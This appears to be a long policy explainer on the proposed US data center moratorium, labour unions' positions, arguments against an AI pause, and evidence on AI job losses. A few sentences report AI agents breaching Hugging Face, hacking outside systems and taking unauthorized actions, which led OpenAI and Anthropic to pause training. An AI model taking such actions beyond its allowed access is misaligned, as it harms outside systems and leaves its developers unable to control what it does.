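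Chrissy Lynch, the Massachusetts AFL-CIO president, declined to support a moratorium at the convention because, she told Axios, hospitals and universities would need the data centers. The Washington State Labor Council's July *Resolution In Support Of High-Road Standards for Data Center Development* (2026) repeats some of the national resolution's wording and adds a call for more construction incentives. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union thought the national resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to meet and compare how AI was affecting their industries.

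### Are the jobs only temporary?

Supporters of a halt reply that construction jobs are temporary and that few people work in a finished data center. The pipefitters' own guide partly supports them, estimating that a medium-sized data center needs 15 to 80 permanent staff, fewer than many supermarkets employ.

Larger sites are expected to create more permanent jobs. The Michigan campus would create 450, plus 1,500 more jobs across the county, according to *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (Office of Gov. Gretchen Whitmer, 2025). In Festus, Missouri, where several council members lost their seats after approving a data center, the project was due to create 150 jobs, according to *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* (Washington Examiner). These are forecasts by people who favor the projects, and Michigan's county figure probably includes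 jobs in shops and other businesses serving the campus and its workers.

An opponent interviewed by Between the Lines compared the one permanent job created by investment in a data center with the 168 created by investing $54 million in other projects. The comparison is useful to a state deciding where to spend its subsidies, but it matters less to an electrician, because OpenAI would not otherwise spend its money on the projects that create more jobs. Chips also account for much of a data center's cost, which makes the number of jobs per dollar look especially low.

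The unions' better answer is that construction "is about a string of temporary jobs," as Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's construction unions, told Plautz. An electrician can make a career of moving from one building to the next as long as there are new ones to build. The pipefitters add that owners replace a data center's cooling and electrical systems every 10 to 15 years. IBEW Local 43's *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, a letter from the local's business manager about New York's bills, cites years of further work on substations and power lines.

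This answer depends on the boom continuing. Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors organizing campaign, thinks the unions are repeating an old mistake. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he notes that 80% of construction workers belonged to unions at the end of World War II and only 11% do now, although the industry has added almost 7 million jobs. When Washington built its Metro in the 1970s and 1980s, union members took the well-paid work on the system, and nonunion firms took over much of the ordinary building around it. Lerner expects the same to happen with data centers.

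He may be right about the danger, but his history mainly supports organizing nonunion sites while contractors are short of workers. A halt would send union members back to ordinary building work, where they would compete with the nonunion firms that now dominate it.

### The offer in the moratorium bill

Sanders's bill would require union jobs and project labor agreements when construction resumes. The American Association of University Professors, which supports the bill, rejects a "false choice" between good union jobs and democratic control of technology. Shuler used the same phrase in April to defend building data centers responsibly, without a halt.

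In theory, the bill could give construction union members more work, even after a long halt. A contractors' association told Levy that about a third of data center construction is probably union, the same as for commercial building generally. Suppose a region has 3,000 data center construction jobs and union members hold 1,000 of them. Over ten years, they would get 10,000 years of work. If building stopped for two of those years and then resumed with union members in all 3,000 jobs, they would get 24,000. With a six-year halt, they would get 12,000.

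The calculation looks different for the pipefitters. Their president, Mark McManus, says his members work on more than 90% of the country's data center projects. This is consistent with the contractors' estimate, because a site can have union pipefitters and nonunion carpenters. If union members already do 90 of every 100 piping jobs, they would get 900 years of work over ten years without a halt. With a two-year halt, they would get at most 800, even if they did every piping job in the remaining eight years.

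Both examples assume that the halt would end and that the companies would then want just as many data centers. The bill has no end date, and its other conditions have nothing to do with construction. A union member with a mortgage would also find it hard to wait, and many of the later jobs would go to people who are not yet members.

No construction union seems to have accepted the offer. In a December headline, Labor Notes described the construction unions as starting to "inch toward compromise," but the public statements of the large national unions show that they are willing to accept conditions on building, not a pause.

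McManus told Levy that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built." That is a good reason for one union not to boycott data centers, since nonunion contractors would take the jobs, but it doesn't justify opposing a federal moratorium, which would stop those contractors too. State moratoriums are a harder case because developers can move to another state. Aracich (2026), the head of Long Island's construction unions, complained in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* that New York's policy put the island at a competitive disadvantage.

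### Why the unions divide this way

Union members could agree about what AI will do and still disagree about a halt. Suppose a moratorium put 1,000 electricians out of work for a year and saved 3,000 office jobs five years later. The electricians could name the closed sites where they had lost work, and they could vote out a union president who had supported the bill. The office workers would not know whose jobs had been saved, or even that the moratorium had saved any, and most would have no union to speak for them.

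Construction union leaders answer to the electricians. Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that some have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centers. The AFL-CIO has to keep both groups of workers in one federation, which helps explain why its delegates agreed on union labor and left out the moratorium.

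Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that the federation eventually got past a similar dispute over climate change. He thinks this one is harder because "the actual technology is the threat." Some unions have members on both sides of the dispute. SMART, which represents sheet metal and railroad workers, wrote after the June convention that its members were building data centers but that it opposed the use of AI for surveillance and exploitation.

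The moratorium bill does not include pay for the time construction workers would lose. Paying them would remove much of the conflict, because they would no longer bear the cost of protecting other people's jobs.

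## The case against a pause

The construction unions oppose a halt because their members would lose work. Other opponents think a halt would weaken the country, or that it is the wrong remedy for problems they agree are real. Some AI companies have begun delaying their own models but still reject a general pause.

### The race with China

The United States is ahead of China in AI, and President Trump does not want to risk the lead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The day before, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Trump could accept some guardrails, but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" bringing up things that "won't happen." He also thought winning would help deal with the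 risks.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, estimated in June that the US leads China by six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts," Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. He was arguing against an "FDA for AI," an agency that would approve AI systems as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Sanders wants something very similar. Amodei likewise wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). On either estimate, a year without American progress could erase that lead.

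Some Democrats agree with Trump about this. On the day Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a moratorium "idiocy" that would let China move faster, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who had compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag."

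The administration also thinks state laws slow American companies down. A company that has to follow dozens of rulebooks spends time on compliance that a Chinese competitor can spend on research. At Davos in January, Sacks said he feared a "fit of pessimism" from too much regulation of AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that he counted Sanders's call for a moratorium as part of that approach. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas. The complaint about state laws would be more persuasive if Congress had passed a national law to replace them. Until it does, removing them would leave companies with very few rules written for AI.

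Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, which a lead of a few months can't provide, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He favors pausing AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

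The United States could lose part of its lead under this plan. If it were eight months ahead and spent four of them on failed negotiations, it would resume development four months ahead. That loss is reasonable if China is fairly likely to agree, or if an uncontrolled superintelligence would be much worse than a smaller lead. Trump has no reason to accept it, because he expects the dangers not to materialize.

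The AI race with China has little to do with the people Sanders talked about in April, because a truck driver can lose his job to American AI even if the United States is winning.

### What the administration offers instead

In May, Trump postponed an order on AI because he did not want to get "in the way of that lead," Fortune (2026) reported. In June he signed one setting up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government. On 29 September, he persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page agreement on safety, which he called "morally binding." The agreement calls for four levels of checks on the companies, some by their own boards and some by outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility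 for safety. Amodei signed but said the agreement was only "a start."

Supporters of self-policing argue that companies understand their systems better than any regulator and can change their practices in days. The case against it grew stronger the same afternoon, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

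### Rationing AI

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would make the country less competitive. Investors might build abroad instead.

Suppose data centers are full today and demand for AI grows by 30% a year. After two years without new capacity, customers would want 69% more than the data centers could supply. More efficient software would close some of the gap, as would better chips if the bill allowed companies to install them. Companies would have to close the rest by raising prices or limiting use.

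The moratorium would not close any existing data center, so McNeill's warning applies more to future growth than to the services people already have. Supporters of a halt reply that data centers also compete with households for electricity. Daly reports that a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes. Food & Water Watch's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026) backed the bill partly because of this competition.

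If McNeill is right, a moratorium might do some of what Sanders wants, since an employer who can't get enough computing can't replace as many people. But higher prices would hurt other users first. The uses that eliminate jobs could be among the last to stop, because a company that saves $60,000 a year by replacing a clerk can pay far more for AI than a student who wants help with algebra.

A shortage would also favor companies that already own a lot of computers, because new competitors could not build their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in July that AI should be widely available so that a handful of companies and governments cannot control it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta would benefit from that policy, but Sanders also fears concentrated power, and his moratorium could increase it.

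### Sharing the gains

The standard economic objection to a halt is that it gives up money that could have compensated the people who lose out from AI. Under the principle Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks set out in 1939, a change increases total wealth if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

Suppose an insurer replaces 40 claims clerks, each earning $50,000 a year, with software that costs $500,000 a year. It saves $1.5 million a year. If the clerks spend six months out of work and then find jobs at $40,000, together they lose $1.2 million in the first year and $400,000 in each later year. The insurer could cover those losses and still keep $300,000 in the first year and $1.1 million a year after that. A halt that kept the software out would protect the clerks but forgo the savings.

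If the clerks never work again, however, they lose $2 million a year, which is more than the insurer saves, so its savings could not fully compensate them. The economic case against a pause is therefore much stronger if displaced workers find other jobs, but Sanders fears that many will not.

This argument also depends on someone making the winners compensate the losers. Kaldor and Hicks asked only whether the winners could do so, and an insurer that can keep the whole $1.5 million usually will. In September, Barack Obama advised Democrats to plan for this problem by working out where workers would be displaced and how to respond, ABC News reported. Democrats who want to share the gains without a halt still have to pass a law to do it, and Sanders doubts that Congress will pass one while construction continues.

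### What a pause would be for

"A pause is fine — but then what?" Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, said in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. He wanted to use the time to plan for the country's energy needs, with faster permits and the big technology companies paying for upgrades.

Sanders can partly answer this objection by pointing to the laws that Congress would have to pass before building resumed, but the U.S. Senate text doesn't assign anyone to draft them. The superintelligence bill is better because it would create a department to write rules during the pause. Those rules would be about dangerous AI, so Emanuel could still ask what Congress would do for workers.

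In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is more sympathetic to Sanders than most critics. She thinks his fear of AI is sincere and compares it with his 1982 letter to Ronald Reagan about nuclear weapons. But she objects that a moratorium would try to slow AI indirectly, by regulating buildings to limit computing power, and she thinks too much can go wrong between those steps. It would also affect a lot of other computing, since AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

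Purser would regulate AI directly. She suggests mandatory evaluations of the most advanced models by a stronger federal safety institute, protection for whistleblowers, and broader unemployment insurance. *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (Omaar, 2026) also proposes a separate remedy for each problem. For jobs, Omaar wants Congress to build local industries around data center investment. This might help a town with a data center, but not a clerk in another state whose employer buys AI software.

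Omaar also accuses Sanders of distrusting technology billionaires except when their warnings suit him. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a manufacturer who admits that his product could be dangerous may lose sales, which makes him more believable than one who promises it is safe. The defense is weaker when Sanders quotes the billionaires' forecasts about jobs, because those forecasts also advertise the product.

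The same Congress would have to approve Purser's own proposals, and the threat of a moratorium may help them pass. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the pro-safeguards group Public First Action, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that if the White House failed to get its limited rules, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." A commenter on Purser's essay defended the bill as a way to build a coalition by introducing people worried about jobs or the environment to AI's larger risks.

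Purser worried that a moratorium led by progressives would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. Data center pauses, at least, had Republican support by August. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, its nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. But Purser also thinks the movement is mostly ordinary opposition to local construction, and these candidates fit that description, since people who don't want a data center nearby may have no opinion about superintelligence.

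### What the 2028 Democrats told Axios

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." Only one answered directly. None endorsed a halt to the technology, and only Emanuel came close to criticizing the call. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

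When asked about uncontrollable AI, several other senators' offices responded by discussing data centers and electricity. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona opposed data centers in communities that don't want them. Aides to Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers pay their own energy costs. Senator Chris Murphy's office sent an essay in which he dismissed talk of ethical AI as "whitewash."

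Even Sanders's closest allies on data centers avoided saying whether AI development should be halted. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff mentioned her moratorium bill and declined to comment on a halt. Khanna, who had rejected a complete moratorium in February, now supported a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. On AI development, he said only that companies should follow the principles in the pope's encyclical on AI.

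The survey found few leading Democrats prepared to defend a development pause, but the others did not necessarily oppose one. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought some of them might be waiting for the November midterms. Data centers were also an easier subject for them, since a Fox News poll had found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community.

### Companies that delay their own models

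The AI industry no longer has a single position on slowing down. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Trump and his allies regard the concerns behind such calls as overblown or self-serving, Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed some of their own work.

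Developers usually train a model first to predict text and other data, which is called pretraining, and later reward it for succeeding at tasks, which is called reinforcement learning. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because its agents had breached Hugging Face and there was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards.

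Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted of the two companies that "neither is stopping."

On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Whenever a model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it to help improve later models.

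In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable." He thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. This is compatible with Anthropic's request in June, because someone can want a way to slow or stop AI development without wanting to use it yet.

Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay may seem more significant because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway, which outsiders can't easily rule out. Steven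 Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing," and not only ad hoc decisions to slow down.

Sanders's moratorium bill would take such decisions away from the companies. Anthropic chose the length of its delay, can end it without asking anyone, and can keep building data centers in the meantime. Under the moratorium, it would have to stop building them until Congress allowed it to resume, but it could start the training run on time in an existing data center.

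The superintelligence bill comes closer to what Anthropic did, since it would stop development of advanced models. It would also stop every American company at once, so none would fall behind a domestic competitor by being careful. Amodei also wants a law that applies to everyone. According to Lifland, Amodei would let the government block dangerous training or releases, and would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much better model to improve future ones. Development would continue under Amodei's plan unless the government stopped it, while Sanders's bill would halt it until a new department had written rules and approved a company's plans.

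Neither company delayed its models to protect jobs. Anthropic could fix its security, start training in January and sell the finished model to employers who want to replace their staff.

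## Will AI eliminate jobs on the scale they fear?

The case for pausing AI to protect workers depends heavily on how many would otherwise lose their jobs to it. Sanders and his Senate staff have predicted that over the next ten years AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, manufacturing and warehouse jobs will disappear without substantial regulation, and millions of drivers will very likely lose their work.

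Employment figures up to December 2026 show no losses close to this scale. The best evidence of harm is that employers seem to be hiring people in their early twenties less often for work that AI can do. Of the three predictions, the one about drivers is the most plausible.

### How the staff reached 97 million

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff wrote that they had asked ChatGPT about job displacement. More exactly, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model rate the tasks that make up each job, and then turned the ratings into job losses:

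1. They took lists of tasks for 774 occupations from O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department. There were 15,638 tasks, of which 11,905 were core parts of an occupation and the rest supplemental.
2. They asked GPT-4.1 what AI and machines could do with each task in the next ten years: automate none of it, automate it with a human involved, automate part of it, or automate all of it.
3. They combined the ratings into an automation score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
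4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

The staff predicted the loss of 97 million jobs in total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 163.6 million people had jobs in October 2026, so the predicted loss was about three jobs in five.

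The example below applies the method to heavy-truck drivers. It uses invented tasks and ratings that are much simpler than the real ones, and it counts a partly automated task as half.

| Task | Weight | Rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the highway | 2 | All of it | 2 |
| Checking brakes and tires | 2 | Part of it | 1 |
| Securing the load | 2 | None of it | 0 |
| Planning the route | 1 | All of it | 1 |
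| Unloading by hand | 1 | None of it | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4 out of a possible 8, or 50%. If the staff treated that as the share of the country's 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers who would be displaced, they would get 1.1 million lost jobs. Their actual result was 47%, or 1,031,940 jobs.

But a truck that can drive itself and can't secure its own load doesn't necessarily halve the number of drivers a company needs. If someone still has to ride along, the company needs as many drivers as before. If it sends trucks between depots with no one in the cab and has local workers load them at each end, it might eliminate far more than half of its drivers. The score is the same in both cases. It also leaves out how long each task takes, although driving fills most of a trucker's day and planning the route takes a few minutes.

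The method also leaves out what the machines cost, whether the law allows them and whether customers want them. Rating thousands of tasks doesn't make the total much more reliable, because a model that overestimates what machines can do will probably overestimate it for most of the tasks. The errors would then add up instead of canceling out.

The estimate of 97 million jobs replaced makes no allowance for new ones. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 800,000 jobs a month. Americans already leave or lose around 5 million jobs a month, and most of them find others. The staff answered that AI might take the new jobs too, so a laid-off factory worker could not simply learn to code. That is a serious possibility, but they did not test it in their calculation.

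The staff acknowledged much of this, writing that no one knew exactly what would happen and calling their result "one potential future," in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Sanders was less cautious and, according to Common Dreams, feared that 100 million "may be an underestimate."

The estimate is a useful rough guide to which occupations contain a lot of automatable work, but it is not good evidence that 97 million people, or any other particular number, will lose their jobs.

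### Why automating a task may not eliminate a job

Programmers have had capable AI tools for longer than most workers, so their experience is a good test of what happens when AI takes over a large part of a job. In a 2026 study that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

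Coding is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix whatever breaks. Suppose coding takes 40 of every 100 hours a team works, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%). Coding then takes 14 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the team finishes the same work in 74 hours. It can therefore produce about 35% more software in 100 hours, which is close to what the study found.

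The effect on jobs then depends on how much software people want. The employer can do without about a quarter of the team if it needs only as much software as before, but needs everyone if it can sell 35% more. The download figures are a bad sign for programmers because they suggest that users did not want much more software than they already had.

Faster coding can save only a limited amount of time while people still do the remaining 60 hours of work. If AI learns to do the reviewing and testing as well, the team's hours could fall suddenly. Job losses might therefore stay small for years and then come quickly, even after a good year for employment.

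### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compared how employment changed in each group after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

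They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

The researchers' headline figure, 19%, combines these two changes. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 by June 2026. If their numbers had grown like those of young people in less exposed jobs, there would have been 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The figure therefore measures a shortfall against that growth, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little came from firms dismissing more. More experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

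The gap has also grown, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 on the simpler measure the researchers now use. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but the researchers had adjusted those figures for changes at each firm.

One important sign that AI may have played a part is that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or rose in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, similarly reports that firms that adopted AI reduced their junior staff relative to their senior staff, mainly by hiring fewer juniors.

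### Doubts about the payroll study

The main rival explanation is interest rates. Technology companies hired heavily when rates were close to zero and cut back when they rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI-exposed jobs more broadly were already getting worse by then. Brynjolfsson's team also found that employment in more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.

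The economists have a fairly good reply to the objection that interest rates explain the gap. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. They also found that by November 2022 exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other workers, so the later decline was more than a return to normal.

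Education is harder to deal with. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for how much education each occupation requires. Graduates may have been struggling for some other reason, or AI may be especially good at the work graduates do. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using the payroll records.

It is also unclear whether the gap is as large nationwide. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and jobs exposed to AI. Chandar, one of the three economists, had found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's monthly household survey. That survey reaches about 60,000 households, few of which include a 23-year-old accountant or programmer, so it could easily miss a change in such a small group. But the gap is also larger in ADP's sample than in the Census Bureau's much bigger annual survey. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen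 (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, attributed part of the discrepancy to revisions in how the bureau weights that survey, and wrote that neither their paper nor any other single study was definitive.

AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has yet separated its effect from those of other causes. Even if AI caused all of it, the shortfall would be far below the staff's estimate of 97 million jobs. As a rough guess, 4 million Americans aged 22 to 25 work full-time in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall would then be a little under a million jobs, or about 1% of the staff's estimate. Many of the people who missed out on those jobs would have found other work.

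### The official employment figures

If AI were eliminating 800,000 jobs a month and nothing replaced them, the monthly jobs report would show it immediately. The newest report shows that employers cut only 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add about 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell to 4%, partly because the labor force shrank by 178,000.

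PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that the government had also lowered its job counts for the previous two months by a combined 78,000. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a monthly change statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so the loss of 6,000 is well within the margin of error. Job growth has been slow this year, averaging 71,000 a month, but the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that even the recent average of 47,000 was enough to keep unemployment steady, because net immigration is close to zero.

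If AI were quickly eliminating certain kinds of work, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before the release. This is compatible with the Stanford findings, because a change confined to people in their early twenties can easily go unnoticed in a measure covering all workers.

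### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the firm's figures, reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026. That was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier.

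The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reported that AI was the leading reason for cuts for three months in a row up to May. Employers attributed very few cuts to AI in October, then 20,992 in November, more than 16 times as many. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

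Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive who cuts staff because sales are poor may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. The headline of Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) adds that the labor data "isn't buying it." Other employers may hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity, and the 112,713 figure leaves out people whom companies quietly decide not to hire.

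Even at face value, the figure comes to about 13,000 cuts a month, less than 1% of normal monthly layoffs in the United States. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% from the same months of 2025, to 692,510. More than half of that drop came from government, which had cut an unusually large number of jobs in 2025, so the drop is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Technology companies, which are among the heaviest users of AI, announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

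### Factories and warehouses

Sanders's prediction about factories goes further than his own staff's estimates, none of which is close to 100%. His staff estimated that machines would replace 61% of team assemblers, 76% of stockers and order fillers, and 81% of laborers who move freight and stock by hand.

The United States has between 12 and 13 million manufacturing jobs. Employers would have to cut more than 100,000 a month to eliminate them all in ten years. The country lost about a third of its factory jobs in the 2000s, the worst decade on record. Recently it has gained 101,000 from December 2025 to October 2026, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, and another 13,000 in November. Congress has not passed the regulation that Sanders said would prevent the losses, so regulation can't explain the gains.

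Car plants show why factory jobs are hard to eliminate completely. Robots have welded and painted car bodies for decades, but people still do much of the final assembly, fitting flexible parts such as wiring and trim into awkward spaces. Humanoid robots might eventually do some of this work. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, one spent much of 2025 on the repetitive job of loading sheet-metal parts for welding.

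The deal that Stellantis and Microsoft announced on the day of the press conference is weak evidence either way. An AI project at a carmaker could be anything from a robot to software that spots faulty parts or answers customers' questions, so no one can tell from the number of projects how many workers they would replace. Employment at makers of motor vehicles and parts fell by about 2,700 from August to October, a very small change.

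Warehouses are easier to automate because a company can design the building around the machines. Sanders's staff quoted Walmart as saying that machines handled more than half the volume at its fulfillment centers, twice the share a year earlier. They also quoted UPS as saying that it used 3 million fewer hours of work in the last quarter of 2024 than a year earlier to handle the same number of packages. Those hours equal roughly 6,000 full-time jobs, at a company that employed nearly half a million people.

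By mid-2025, Amazon had a million robots and about 1.5 million employees. In October 2025, The New York Times reported, based on internal documents, that the company hoped automation would let it avoid hiring more than 600,000 American workers by 2033 while selling twice as many products. If that happens, Amazon's workforce might not shrink at all. But hundreds of thousands of people would miss out on jobs that growth would once have created, which is a more believable danger than the disappearance of warehouse work.

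Jobs in transportation and warehousing grew by 104,000 from February to October and fell by 13,000 in November. Couriers and messengers accounted for 71,000 of the added jobs, and delivering packages still takes a lot of drivers.

### Drivers

Driverless vehicles already carry paying passengers. Common Dreams reported in October 2025 that Waymo, Google's sister company, was running driverless taxis in Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco, Atlanta and Austin. Waymo had about 2,500 cars that November, more than three times as many as at the start of the year.

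If each car works 16 hours a day, seven days a week, it covers 112 hours a week, the work of almost three full-time drivers, so 2,500 cars could replace about 7,000 people. Replacing a million would take around 360,000 cars. To reach that number in ten years, the fleet would have to grow by about 64% a year, much slower than it grew in 2025. That is conceivable, although growth usually slows as a fleet gets larger, and companies would need permission from many more cities and states.

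Trucking matters more for Sanders's claim because it employs more people. Sanders's staff found that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, had told investors it could reduce customers' driver costs by 24 to 40%, and listed "no workers compensation" among the advantages. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with a few trucks, then put a human observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request.

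Highway driving between depots is the easiest part of trucking to automate. City deliveries are harder because someone has to carry the package to the door. Most bus drivers drive school buses, and few parents would want 50 children to ride without an adult. For "millions" of drivers to lose their jobs, companies would need to replace most long-distance truckers and a large share of taxi and delivery drivers. That could happen by 2036, but the Sanders staff's estimate of about a million heavy-truck jobs is a more reasonable guide to the losses driverless trucks might cause.

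The official payroll count could miss some of these losses. It excludes most self-employed people, including many Uber and Lyft drivers. If driverless taxis took their passengers, the drivers' earnings would probably fall well before they quit driving, and no company would announce a layoff.

### How far to trust the executives

The executives whose forecasts Sanders quotes often see new systems before the public does, but their forecasts also advertise their products. Mechanize, a start-up that Sanders's staff quoted, calls its potential market "absurdly large" and measures it by the total income workers earn.

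The record of earlier forecasts is mixed. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million driverless Tesla taxis by the following year, a deadline he missed by years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. By that October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but not yet of programming in general. He had been roughly right about the task, at least at Anthropic, but the company was still hiring engineers.

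Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would reduce the company's office workforce. Four months later, Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts, but Jassy said they were about the company's culture and not really driven by AI yet.

When Amodei warned about entry-level white-collar jobs in May 2025, he also said that unemployment could rise to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. The Stanford findings suggest he may have been right about which workers would be hit first. Unemployment is at 4%, well below that range, but his five years do not end until May 2030.

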